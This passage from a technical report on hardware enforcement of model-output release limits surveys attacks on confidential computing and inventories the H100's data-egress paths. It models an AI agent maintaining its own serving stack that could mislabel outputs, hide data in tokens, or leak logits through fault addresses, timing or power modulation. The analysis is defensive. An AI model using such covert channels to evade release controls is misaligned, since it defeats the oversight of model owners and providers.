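Some attackers start inside the protected area. For example, a provider might use an AI agent, running on the model being served, to maintain its inference service. The agent could edit the serving code, label outputs, assign requests to customers and submit programs to the GPU, but it would have no physical access.

Confidential computing does not keep this agent out, because the agent's code runs inside the protected virtual machine. Attestation would not expose the agent either, because the signed launch measurement described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) would stay the same if the agent changed the service an hour after launch.

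In the table, the agent has the tenant's powers. A firmware gate would stop it from exceeding the count or reusing a release authority. The agent could still mislabel outputs unless an approved sampler writes them, hide data in ordinary tokens at the slow rate calculated earlier, and waste the partner's allowance. If it had the credentials that sign policies, it would also have the model owner's powers and could raise the limit, so those credentials must be kept where the agent cannot reach them.

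Running programs on the GPU may be an attacker's most dangerous ability. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack by a program that shares a desktop or workstation GPU with its victim. The attack uses Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one part of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows, to gain read and write access across the GPU's memory. This broke the assumption that the GPU keeps one program's memory separate from another's. The attacker's program then recovered another program's private encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key stayed in memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. The experiment did not test data-centre GPUs in confidential mode. But a gate's signing key or count would stay in place for much longer than 0.6 milliseconds, so storing either in memory shared with other programs' data would be risky.

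Interest in this kind of attacker is growing. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work. Threat modelling for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure came fifth for cost-effectiveness. The ranking is based on opinion, and the paper discloses a conflict of interest, as some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells related testing services. Still, such an agent looks like the best reason to move the check into firmware, because its control is extensive but limited to software.

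### A state that owns the building

A state with its own data centre, or one that can take over someone else's, has time and physical access. It can open the server, attach instruments, replace parts that break and order the operator's staff to help. In 2025 two groups of researchers showed that an attacker needs far fewer resources than this to defeat confidential computing on current CPUs.

Both groups used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built theirs for an attack called Battering RAM. KU Leuven says the module costs less than 50 euros and the attack requires limited physical access to the server's motherboard. It works on systems with DDR4, an older generation of server memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the interposer can switch from normal operation to redirecting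 protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt or replay encrypted memory. The attack affects SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs. Intel acknowledges that the researchers gained arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory and that attackers could use the method against SGX's attestation keys.

Battering RAM showed that encrypted memory may not return what the processor last wrote there. If the release count were kept in a confidential virtual machine's memory, an attacker might record the encrypted value at 20 and put it back when the count reached 100. R3 forbids this kind of replay, though nobody has reported trying it on a release counter.

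The other group, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, had already read encrypted SGX data from DDR4 memory in an attack called WireTap. Their next attack, *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, targeted DDR5, the memory in current servers. The group built its equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while an earlier estimate for this kind of setup was around $170,000. The attacker must also control the host's operating system, as an operator or a state in possession of the machine normally would.

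TEE.fail exploits deterministic encryption. When the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same. An observer can learn which encrypted values correspond to which data and work out a secret from the pattern of reads. Intel had moved to this form of encryption to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

Chuang and colleagues took an Intel machine in fully trusted status and extracted the key that certifies its attestation keys. They could then sign reports for protected environments that did not exist, under either SGX or TDX, the latter being Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. They also recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from a malicious host, but an attacker could still observe the encrypted data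 on the memory bus.

In the GPU attack, the researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from one computer as belonging to another, alongside a forged CPU report. They did not break into the GPU itself. Two applications, one for running notebooks and one a front end for a language model, accepted the combination while their workloads ran without hardware protection. The attack exploited the assumption that a valid CPU report and a valid GPU report describe the same machine. A model owner who relied on such a pair might send the weights to an unprotected computer, where no release check would be enforced.

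Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain system whose nodes all share one master key. They extracted a private key from a single node and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. The attack did not use the stolen Intel key, so better protection for attestation keys would not have prevented it. A provider should therefore avoid giving every release gate the same secret, and should expect to lose the secrets of any machine an attacker can open.

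### How the vendors replied

Intel maintains in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, as it had said earlier. For WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, but it pointed to an integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors that adds protection against redirected addresses. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. It takes the same position in its bulletin on redirected memory, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which credits members of the KU Leuven group. A firmware update would not solve the underlying problem, because Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption in existing processors.

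Vendors sometimes fix attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the AMD Security Processor, the small processor that manages SEV-SNP. AMD also considered this attack outside its threat model but still released fixes, some of them in December 2025. The bulletin is especially relevant to a firmware gate, which would run on the same general kind of processor. AMD may have responded differently here simply because of what firmware can fix.

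Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. Some blockchain systems have responded to TEE.fail by requiring proof that a server is in a known cloud facility, or by accepting only CPUs on a list of those in places known to be secure. These measures are sensible against a hobbyist with a server at home, but they would not help against a state that controls the facility, because the proof of location would be accurate and the attacker would still have physical access to the server.

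The vendors' threat models also differ. NVIDIA's, as Gu and colleagues present it, includes an attacker who watches the connection between CPU and GPU. But NVIDIA's protection depends on CPUs whose makers exclude an attacker who watches the connection to memory. Anyone designing a gate for the combined system has to accept both companies' exclusions. Academic schemes often exclude the same attackers. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for attesting the properties of large models, trusts the H100's hardware and excludes memory interposers and swapped GPUs.

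### Whether memory inside the package is safe

The memory attacks used an interposer in a socket, but an H100 has no such socket for its main memory. Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same sealed package as the processor. Gu and colleagues list opening the package and probing this memory as out of scope. They explain that modern packages have many dense, protective layers, so the attack would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip.

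This argument rests on cost, so it is weaker against a state that can afford to destroy several GPUs. The estimated cost of memory interposition fell from $170,000 to under $1,000 once someone tried to do it cheaply. But opening a chip package is much harder than fitting a board into a socket, so its cost may not fall as sharply.

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) argue in *CloakLM* against relying on confidential computing alone. They say it controls who can read HBM but leaves the contents in plaintext, so physical probing or a firmware-level bypass could still recover the weights. They also say every participating component must be inside the protected boundary, because a single component outside it breaks the protection. Most inference, they add, runs outside confidential mode because of a slowdown of roughly 10–20%. Their software shuffles the model's weights and scatters them through memory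 so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble.

Jain and colleagues intend this defence to make theft harder, and they do not claim that it protects against a compromised host operating system, hypervisor or firmware. Their evidence for the physical threat is also weaker for HBM than for other routes. Hermes, the attack they cite for perfect reconstruction of a model, read traffic between the CPU and GPU, which confidential mode now encrypts. Their description of HBM still matters to a gate, because a candidate release would sit there in plaintext before anyone approved it. If that release were a list of log-probabilities, shuffling the weights would not hide it.

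Sources disagree on whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that HBM is unprotected on the earlier H100 but encrypted on the Blackwell B100. The study could not measure this because no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time. Jain and colleagues, writing later, describe HBM as unencrypted on both generations and say that encrypting it would add prohibitive overhead to every memory access.

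NVIDIA's release notes seem to support Jain and colleagues. According to the notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory, but the entry for the B200, a Blackwell GPU with HBM, has no such statement. The difference would make sense, because the RTX card's memory chips are outside the GPU package, where a probe could reach the connections. Still, an omission from release notes is weak evidence. For the newer Vera Rubin system, NVIDIA promises protection of "GPU execution, memory, and register states" on its *Confidential AI Solutions* page, but access control without encryption could also fit that description. Until NVIDIA explicitly states that it encrypts HBM, a designer should assume that someone who can probe the package can read the memory's contents.

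Gekker and colleagues' ranking suggests that many experts want something stronger. Confidential computing came fourth among the most important areas of work, and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights came eighth.

### The dispute over controls held by the vendor

A buyer may fear the chip's maker more than the owner of the building, particularly if the maker answers to a foreign government. This fear became a public dispute in 2025. In May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled AI chips to include location verification within 180 days of enactment. A bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. Supporters wanted to detect chips smuggled to China. Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, also favoured rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

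China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking features. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a built-in remote control would be a permanent weakness that hostile actors could find and use. He distinguished it from optional software under the owner's control. In December 2025 NVIDIA said it had developed location-verification software that customers could choose to install. Both the bill and the Chinese government's stance may have changed since 2025.

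Both sides have reasonable concerns. A legislator trying to stop smuggling cannot rely on software that the smuggler might not install. But a control that works against the owner's wishes could be misused by anyone able to steal its keys or compel their use. Closed firmware makes the dispute harder to resolve because outsiders cannot confirm either the Chinese regulator's suspicions or NVIDIA's denial.

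Release enforcement falls somewhere between optional software and a kill switch. Advancing the security epoch cancels every outstanding authority, so whoever controls the epoch can halt all protected releases at once, though ordinary answers would continue. If only the model owner holds that power, a chip buyer seems to have little reason to object, since it affects only the owner's model. If the vendor or a government holds it, Reber's objection has some force. The vendor could reduce the concern by letting each model owner install its own policy key and by publishing the firmware that uses it. But the vendor would still sign that firmware, and a government that could compel the vendor might order a version that accepts another key.

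## Finding every path by which data leaves the accelerator

A release count is accurate only if every release passes through the gate. Suppose the partner in Das's example has used all 100 log-probability responses and the firmware refuses the 101st. If compromised serving code can get the same numbers off the chip by another route, it needs no release authority, the count stays at 100, and the provider's log looks normal. R6, the closure of other paths, is therefore essential, because even a well-built gate can't enforce the limit if another path is open.

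An egress path is any route by which data can leave the accelerator's protected memory. Das lists the kinds to look for, including memory visible to the host, DMA, links between accelerators, debugging tools, telemetry (readings such as power and temperature), storage and network services. The list is general, so an engineer has to make a specific one for each device.

A device with only one exit would take much less work to secure. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* describes Ryan Greenblatt's idea that if a GPU's only exit is a wire that carries at most 100 GB per day, even an attacker who fully controls the GPU cannot remove more than that in a day. The cap works without encrypting or recognising the data, but it is loose because it has to leave room for customers' text. The post roughly estimates both OpenAI's daily text output and the size of a frontier model at 1 TB, so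 a cap of 1 TB per day would delay theft of the weights by about a day. Log-probabilities are far smaller than the weights. The full logit vectors for 100 responses take up 12.8 GB, so an attacker could send them out seven times a day under a 100 GB cap.

### The H100's engines and keys

Data can leave NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, by many paths. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) traces most of them. It was the first version of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the IBM and Ohio State study discussed earlier, and the 2026 version revises some of its judgements.

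In confidential mode, the H100 sets aside most of its memory (90%, for example) as a compute protected region, which the host cannot read directly. Once a program on the GPU's compute units has accessed this region, the hardware stops that program from accessing any memory outside it. This helps a release gate considerably, because a compromised program cannot write log-probabilities to memory outside the region itself and has to get another part of the chip to move them out.

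The parts that might send data out of the accelerator are small control processors and copy engines, which are hardware blocks that move data between memories. When the GPU starts, the driver in the tenant's virtual machine and one of the control processors agree on a master secret, from which they derive all the other session keys.

| Engine | Main job | Session keys | Keys for outbound data |
|---|---|---|---|
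| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Checks the signatures on the GSP's firmware before starting it | None listed | None listed |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and answers the driver | 6 | 4 |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Verifies signed commands and wipes memory | 6 | 0 |
| Eight logical copy engines | Move data in and out of protected memory | 32 | 16 |

The keys give a first indication of where data can leave the accelerator. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so it has no key for sending data out. The 20 outbound keys belong to the GSP and the copy engines, so a gate would mostly have to control data leaving through those components.

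An ordinary answer starts in protected memory. A copy engine encrypts it and places it in a staging buffer, a block of ordinary host memory that both the GPU and the virtual machine can reach. Software in the virtual machine then copies the encrypted data into its own private memory and decrypts it. CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which most AI programs use the GPU, has a closed driver, so Gu and colleagues had to infer this path from the keys the driver requested. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* supports the inference for the next generation. While 8.25 GiB left a GPU, a probe on the virtual machine's decryption software counted 17,505 calls that handled 8.44 GiB.

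### Encryption does not limit what the tenant receives

This encryption stops the host from reading data on its way to the tenant's virtual machine, but does not limit what the virtual machine receives. If the serving software requests all the hidden states the model has computed, the copy engine encrypts them correctly and the virtual machine decrypts them. In the benchmark, this path carried about 10 GB/s, fast enough to move the 12.8 GB of full logit vectors in under two seconds.

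This is sensible for NVIDIA's purpose. The tenant normally owns the data, so the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe places the virtual machine inside the trusted boundary. Release enforcement, however, must also guard against the serving software, which might export too much because a partner has compromised it or because an AI agent maintains it. A designer must therefore either treat the virtual machine as outside the controlled boundary or extend that boundary to cover it.

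If the virtual machine is outside the trust boundary, every path that ends there becomes an exit, and none of the existing session keys can protect a release, because the driver in the virtual machine has a copy of each one. Those keys also could not separate customers, because all the channels on one copy engine share the same keys, so eight copy engines provide only eight outbound keys for user programs. The gate would have to encrypt protected responses with a different key, such as the partner's public key.

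Extending the boundary to enclose the virtual machine would leave NVIDIA's hardware unchanged. The exits would then be the virtual machine's network connections, disks, logs and administrator logins, and the software inside would have to enforce the count. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1 from around the start of 2026, describes a strict version that RAND recommended in 2024 for protecting weights. The protected environment may run only audited, signed code that returns the model's response and cannot output the weights, their encryption key or intermediate values. That rule would suit a service that returns only text, but the partner's log-probabilities would need an exception. A large serving program that changes every few weeks would also be hard to audit.

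The inventory below uses the first option, which treats the virtual machine as outside. This option is stricter, and it is the only one of the two that works against an agent inside the serving software.

### Driver calls and memory reads

The driver manages the GPU by sending commands to the GSP, which replies. Gu and colleagues found 1,588 command types in NVIDIA's development kit. Both sides encrypt the contents of their messages but leave the queue headers and a table of memory addresses readable by the host. The host can find that table by scanning memory, because the table's first entry is its own address. The host can then often identify a running command from the number of queue slots the command occupies.

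This leak reveals little about a model's output. Tampering with the queues is a bigger concern for a gate. The host can alter the pointers that mark the next message to read or write, and the 2026 version of the study warns that this could reorder, repeat or omit commands. The 2025 version had dismissed similar tampering with SEC2's queue as denial of service, which confidential computing does not try to prevent. The later judgement is safer to build on. If the gate relied on a command from the driver to spend a unit of allowance, a missing command could leave a release uncounted, and a repeated one could use up the partner's allowance. The gate itself should record the spending, and each command it accepts needs an authenticated sequence number.

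A designer would also have to find out which of the 1,588 commands can return data from protected memory. At least one lets the driver request a read of GPU memory by giving a size, a source address and a destination in the staging buffer. The GSP then encrypts the data and copies it there. Over the life of one virtual machine, Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 such transfers, 453 of them reads. The transfers ranged from 8 to 4,096 bytes.

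These amounts are small compared with model weights, but 453 reads of the largest size would total almost 1.9 MB. That is about as much data as 45 of the partner's responses, if each contained the top 20 log-probabilities at 500 positions. A compromised driver could also make many more requests than a normal one. This path looks easy to close, because firmware already performs every copy and could refuse any read from memory that holds protected model information.

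### Unified memory and cached state

Unified memory lets a program use CPU and GPU memory as if they were one. NVIDIA's driver moves pages (fixed-size blocks of memory) between them as needed, so data can leave the GPU without a program explicitly exporting it.

This process is more complicated in confidential mode. SEC2 first checks signed commands from the driver and sets up 16 launch channels in protected memory. To move a page, the driver encrypts a list of copy commands and puts it in the staging buffer. A launch channel decrypts the list inside protected memory and starts it on a copy engine, which encrypts any data it sends outside.

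These steps prove that the commands came from the tenant's driver and that nobody changed them on the way, but they don't restrict which commands the driver may issue. A compromised driver could write a valid list that moves a page of logits into the virtual machine. To prevent this, the gate would have to mark protected pages as immovable, and something beneath the driver would have to enforce the mark.

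When serving software runs short of GPU memory, it may move cached attention state, the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens, to the host and bring it back later. This cache is protected model information, so moving it creates a related exit. The Blackwell benchmark advises against the practice in confidential mode because the encrypted connection is slow. The risk of exposing the cache is a stronger reason for a release gate to forbid it. Alternatively, the gate could encrypt the cache with a key that never leaves the GPU, so the virtual machine could store it but not read it.

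### Fault reports and leftover data

When a GPU program tries to use an invalid address, the GSP sends the driver an encrypted fault report. Gu and colleagues deliberately caused such faults to trace the path. The host can't read the reports, but it can see when a new one arrives, because NVIDIA exposes the position of the latest report in a register. The researchers consider the risk low because faults are rare.

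That reasoning fails for a program that causes faults deliberately. A fault report normally includes the address that failed, which the program chooses. If the program could set 40 bits of it freely, each fault would carry 5 bytes to the virtual machine, and 17 faults would carry the top-20 list for one position. The gate could shorten the reported addresses, but the driver needs some of that detail to manage unified memory. Stopping any program after a few invalid accesses would probably be more practical.

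Data could also leave when the cloud operator moves a GPU from one virtual machine to another. SEC2 can reset the GPU, which deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before that memory becomes visible again. A release gate's buffers would need the same wipe, but the release count must survive it.

### Registers, management and debugging

The host controls a GPU partly through registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status. In confidential mode, a firewall hides most of them. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB register space on one H100 in normal mode and another in confidential mode. They read four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads per GPU. On the confidential GPU, 99.78% of the reads returned zero and 0.19% returned an error. The remaining 1,042 reads, or 0.02%, returned some other value.

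A zero can mean that the firewall blocked the read or that no register exists at that address, so the 99.78% is not exactly the share of registers blocked. A comparison with the GPU in normal mode is more informative. In normal mode, 7.94% of reads, or about 333,000, returned a non-zero value, so confidential mode hid more than 99% of what had been readable.

The 1,042 remaining fields still matter to a gate. A program on the GPU almost certainly cannot set them all, but if it could, they would hold about 4 kB, enough for roughly 50 top-20 lists each time the host reads them. NVIDIA does not document most of its registers, so nobody outside the company can say how many of these fields a program could influence. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed fields do. Their scan covered only reads, so it does not show which registers the host can change.

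The server's management controller is a separate computer that lets an operator run the machine remotely, even when its main operating system is off. Gu and colleagues include it in their threat model because an attacker could use it to query or change the GPU's settings, but they did not test what it can read. For a gate, the controller should return only a fixed list of health readings that no program on the GPU can control.

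NVIDIA's confidential mode already closes some telemetry paths. The Blackwell benchmark found that NVIDIA's GPU profiling tools switch off detailed tracing in this mode so that protected memory cannot leak through the profiler. NVIDIA also disables the usual timer for GPU operations. The benchmark could still use another timer on the chip, and it reported power draw and utilisation for GPUs in this mode.

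The experiments by Gu and colleagues did not cover physical test and debug ports. A designer would want the manufacturer to lock these ports permanently or make the accelerator wipe protected memory before they open. The H100 already includes the state of certain security fuses in the measurements behind its attestation key. As far as the study shows, there is no public information on whether those fuses control the debug ports.

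Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team but don't record any reply. Earlier drivers used the same keys for wiping memory and for another task. Newer drivers use separate keys, but the researchers don't link this change to their report.

### Links between GPUs, and what Blackwell changed

The GPUs that share a large model usually exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Hopper's first confidential-computing software allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, allows several but encrypts only PCIe traffic. Data between the GPUs travels over NVLink unencrypted for performance reasons, so anyone able to tap the links or their switches could read the activations.

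Blackwell also encrypts NVLink, so a tap on the link no longer yields readable data, but the GPU at the other end still receives everything. A gate on one GPU would be useless if its neighbour ran firmware without a gate, because a compromised program could send the logits to the neighbour and export them from there. Every GPU in the group therefore has to enforce the same rules, and the firmware has to refuse links to any GPU outside the group. The group would also need some way to share a single allowance, or a partner allowed 100 responses could collect 100 from each of eight GPUs.

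The Blackwell benchmark, dated June 2026, measured the overhead of this protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs. It ran each workload with confidential mode on and off.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Large model on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% |
| Same model on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Same model on eight GPUs, 256-token answers | 14% |
| Small model on one GPU, unmodified serving software | 34–39% |
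| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the slowdown comes from commands sent to the GPU, which each take about 12 microseconds longer, and from encrypted NVLink, which loses between 10% and 18% of its bandwidth. Nearly all of the single-GPU slowdown went away after software changes batched the commands and stopped the processor from waiting for each token. The NVLink slowdown remains, and one training run that used 8-bit numbers took 24% longer.

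The low figures deserve some caution. The authors work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in confidential computing, and they tested only one server. They also assumed the system was secure. Still, the paired runs are a better guide than comparisons between differently configured machines. One of the team's early runs showed a 16% loss for a workload that really lost 2%, because the GPU was in a bad state after a previous test.

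Confidential mode also closes some paths entirely by blocking the features that use them. On the B200, it stops network cards from copying data directly from GPU memory and stops GPUs from using the switches between them to broadcast data to several other GPUs at once. Losing direct copying is a drawback for providers because some large services use it to pass cached attention state between machines.

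That exit may reopen with a standard called TDISP, which will let a confidential virtual machine admit a GPU or network card as a trusted device and exchange data with it directly, without the staging buffer. Gu and colleagues note that version 6.19 of the Linux kernel, released in February 2026, added initial support for the encryption and device authentication that TDISP requires. According to the benchmark, direct copying from GPU to network card should return once both devices support the standard. This would be faster, but a gate that checked only the staging buffer would miss that data.

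The benchmark did not cover Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and NVIDIA has given little detail about that hardware's individual paths. An engineer would have to repeat the inventory on it rather than assume the H100's results carry over.

### Accelerators without a confidential mode

Most accelerators that compete with NVIDIA's have no protected region to inventory. elsiejang1 found that, according to public documents at the time, only NVIDIA offered confidential computing on the accelerator itself. A Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that Google's TPUs did not support it, although Google DeepMind's May 2024 safety framework had listed TPUs with confidential computing under its highest security level. Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips also lacked it. These companies may have announced changes since.

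AMD's Instinct GPUs could join a confidential virtual machine through an encrypted connection, but they had no protected area of their own, so the protection depended on the CPU and the link. A firmware gate on any of these chips would first need something like the H100's protected region. Otherwise, host software might bypass the gate and read the logits directly from the accelerator's memory.

This matters to providers that use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on NVIDIA, Google and Amazon hardware. If a partner could choose which hardware served its requests, a limit that held only on NVIDIA's GPUs would not restrict it much.

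### Timing and power as residual leaks

Some information leaks through the timing of normal operation. Gu and colleagues found that memory transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so someone who watches the host's memory can tell large transfers from small ones without decrypting anything. They recommend making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

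A compromised program could use such differences to send data. By delaying some tokens slightly, it could send one bit per token to anyone who timed the traffic. A response of 500 tokens would carry about 62 bytes, less than one top-20 list. Power use might carry more. If a program switched between heavy and light work and the operator read the power meter ten times a second, one bit per reading would leak 108 kB a day, equal to two or three of the partner's top-20 responses. At that rate, a full logit vector for a single position would take more than two days, and 1 TB of weights would take about 25,000 years.

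These rates are illustrative, and a skilled attacker might extract data faster. They suggest that timing and power leaks threaten small, valuable items such as the top-20 lists much more than the weights. Das excludes side channels from his scheme, which is reasonable for a release counter because no controller can require an authority before the chip draws power. A provider can still slow the leak by reporting power less often and in coarser steps, or by sending tokens at fixed intervals, which makes output somewhat slower. It could also estimate the remaining leakage and lower the allowance to compensate.

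### A closure table for one H100

The table applies the inventory to a design in which a single H100 enforces the count in firmware, treats the virtual machine as outside the trust boundary, and encrypts protected responses to the partner's key. "Gated" means protected data leaves only with a release authority. "Disabled" means the design shuts the path to protected data. "Still open" means some information can leave without being counted. Nobody has built this design, so the results assume the firmware can do what the third column requires.

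| Path | In confidential mode now | What the design adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results through the copy engines | Encrypted to the virtual machine | Copies only from approved buffers, with a release authority for protected data | Gated |
| Memory reads through the GSP | Encrypted to the virtual machine | Refusal of protected addresses | Disabled |
| Page moves and cached state | Encrypted to the virtual machine | Protected pages stay on the GPU | Disabled |
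| Links to other GPUs | No encryption on NVLink | No links, since the design uses one GPU | Disabled |
| Direct copies by network cards | No access to protected memory | The same block, kept in later drivers | Disabled |
| Data left for the next user | SEC2 wipes memory | A wipe of the gate's own buffers | Disabled |
| Detailed profiling | Off | A lock on this setting | Disabled |
| Driver commands and replies | Contents encrypted, headers readable | A list of permitted commands, with sequence numbers | Still open until someone reviews the replies |
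| Fault reports | Encrypted, arrival visible | A limit on faults per program | Still open at a low rate |
| Registers | 1,042 fields readable | Nothing without NVIDIA's documentation | Still open |
| Management controller | Not tested | A fixed list of health readings | Still open until tested |
| Debug ports | Not tested | A permanent lock | Still open until tested |
| Ordinary answer text | Encrypted to the virtual machine | A format check | Still open to hidden data |
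| Timing, power and utilisation | Observable | Coarser readings and fixed intervals | Still open at a low rate |

Seven of the 14 paths remain open, but several could be closed without new hardware. NVIDIA presumably knows what its registers, management interface and debug ports expose, so documentation and an independent test could settle those three. Reviewing the replies to 1,588 driver commands would take longer, though a server that only runs models may need only a small fraction of those commands. Ordinary text, timing and power will stay open as long as the GPU serves customers, and the designer can only reduce the rate at which data leaves through them.

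## Choosing where the check runs: firmware, a separate processor or fixed circuits

Every path marked "Gated" or "Disabled" for the single H100 depends on a component that can block a transfer. This component could be one of the GPU's existing control processors, a new processor beside them, the circuits that move data, the network card, or a machine outside the accelerator. Its position determines which paths it can close, how soon a provider could have it, and what anyone can do about a mistake in it.

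In *Part II* of a study for the research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) give a useful comparison of these options for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A FlexHEG device would let an AI developer prove claims about how it uses its accelerators, such as the amount of computation in a training run, without revealing the model. Counting computation differs from counting releases, but both need access to much the same data and protection against similar attackers.

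| Placement | Data within its reach | Ways around it | Speed | Repair | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on a GPU control processor | Nearly everything on the chip | A copy engine that acts without its approval, a firmware flaw | Fast for decisions, slow for bulk data | Signed update | Shortest for a check on the chip, if the vendor helps |
| Added security processor | Whatever the designer connects to it | Any path that does not run through it | Depends on the design | Signed update | Years on the chip, less as a plug-in card |
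| DMA or memory controller | Addresses and lengths, but not meaning | Registers, timing, data copied into unmarked memory | Full speed of the path | None for the circuits | Years |
| Network card | Traffic to other machines | Host memory, disks, links between GPUs | Up to 100 GB/s | Update or replace the card | Shorter, and a third party could build it |
| Device outside the server | Traffic on the cables it watches | Reading the server's memory, side channels | Usually checks a sample afterwards | Replace the device | Possibly months |

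For changes to the chip, Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate 1–4 years to reach all the leading accelerator designs, then 2.7–3.9 years before older accelerators stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7–7.9 years. The second wait matters less for release enforcement than for a treaty that has to cover every powerful chip, because a provider could send the evaluation partner's requests only to servers with the gate. Older servers running the same model would still be an easier target for anyone who broke into the serving software.

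### Firmware on a processor the GPU already has

NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small cores based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, on each GPU. The GSP uses some of these cores and, according to Petrie and Aarne, has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. They consider such processors especially promising because the processors can access the chip's internal state and are on the same piece of silicon, where tampering is harder. A release gate on such a processor might need no new circuits, and NVIDIA could correct mistakes with a signed update.

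The GSP might be able to read every logit, but that does not give it control over every transfer. The H100's copy engines have their own keys and carry out lists of commands from the driver, so they could send logits out without involving the GSP. A firmware gate works only if the existing circuits let the GSP withdraw a copy engine's permission to read particular memory. NVIDIA would know whether they do, but its public documentation does not settle it.

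Requiring the GSP to approve every copy would also slow down ordinary answers. A better design would give the copy engines standing permission to read one buffer that only the approved sampler can write to, and would require approval for all other copies.

Running a security check on the GSP is also risky because the GSP does so much other work. The driver can send it many types of command, and a flaw in the code that handles any of them might give a compromised driver control of the processor that holds the count. NVIDIA could reduce this risk by running the gate on a separate core, provided the hardware isolates that core from the GSP.

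### The Guarantee Processor and the interlock

FlexHEG would add a dedicated Guarantee Processor instead of sharing a busy one. This processor would collect data from the accelerator, check it against agreed rules and sign a certificate that the workload complied. Petrie and Aarne want this processor to be small enough for outsiders to audit and simple enough to publish without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. It would need a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers and an update process that only authorised parties could use.

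They would also like it to have about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power, so it could repeat the work of one of the GPU's 192 compute units. A release gate could work with much less, because it mainly compares addresses, subtracts from an allowance and verifies signatures.

The manufacturer could build the Guarantee Processor into the accelerator or place it alongside as a chiplet, a separate piece of silicon in the same package. A third party could instead put it on a PCIe card that reads the accelerator's memory by DMA. The card would be available sooner, but NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks such reads. A card that only reads memory also cannot stop a copy engine from sending data elsewhere.

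Petrie and Aarne suggest guarding against a backdoor in one processor by using three from different manufacturers and letting the majority decide. A release gate should probably require all three to agree, so that two compromised processors could not release the partner's responses, although one faulty processor could then block them.

The strongest FlexHEG design uses an "interlock", a component that data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. The Guarantee Processor reads and controls this flow, so the design does not rely on the accelerator's internals being trustworthy. The interlock could be a block on the main chip, a chiplet, part of the high-bandwidth memory, or a separate relay. The design comes close to meeting R6 because a single component governs the main exits.

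An interlock that treats the accelerator as a black box could not determine where a block of numbers came from, so release enforcement would still require either a strict output format or a trustworthy link to the approved sampler.

Moving the interlock closer to the arithmetic makes it more expensive. Petrie and Aarne give the H100's approximate bandwidth as 3 TB/s to its memory, 900 GB/s over NVLink and 128 GB/s over PCIe. They compare the work of encrypting this traffic, at about 75 operations per byte, with the chip's capacity of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second:

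share of capacity = bandwidth × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

The result is about 11% for memory, 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe. (The published calculation for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but 0.5% is correct for 128 GB/s.) These are order-of-magnitude figures, since dedicated encryption circuits might do better. *SeDA* (2025), a design for secure accelerators, reports the same difficulty with memory traffic, because one encryption engine is too slow for the accelerator and several take up significant hardware. A gate at the PCIe exit therefore needs far fewer resources than one that processes all memory traffic.

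The FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use at high resolution. It may help to identify workloads, but it does not show how fast an interlock would be or whether it could block a transfer.

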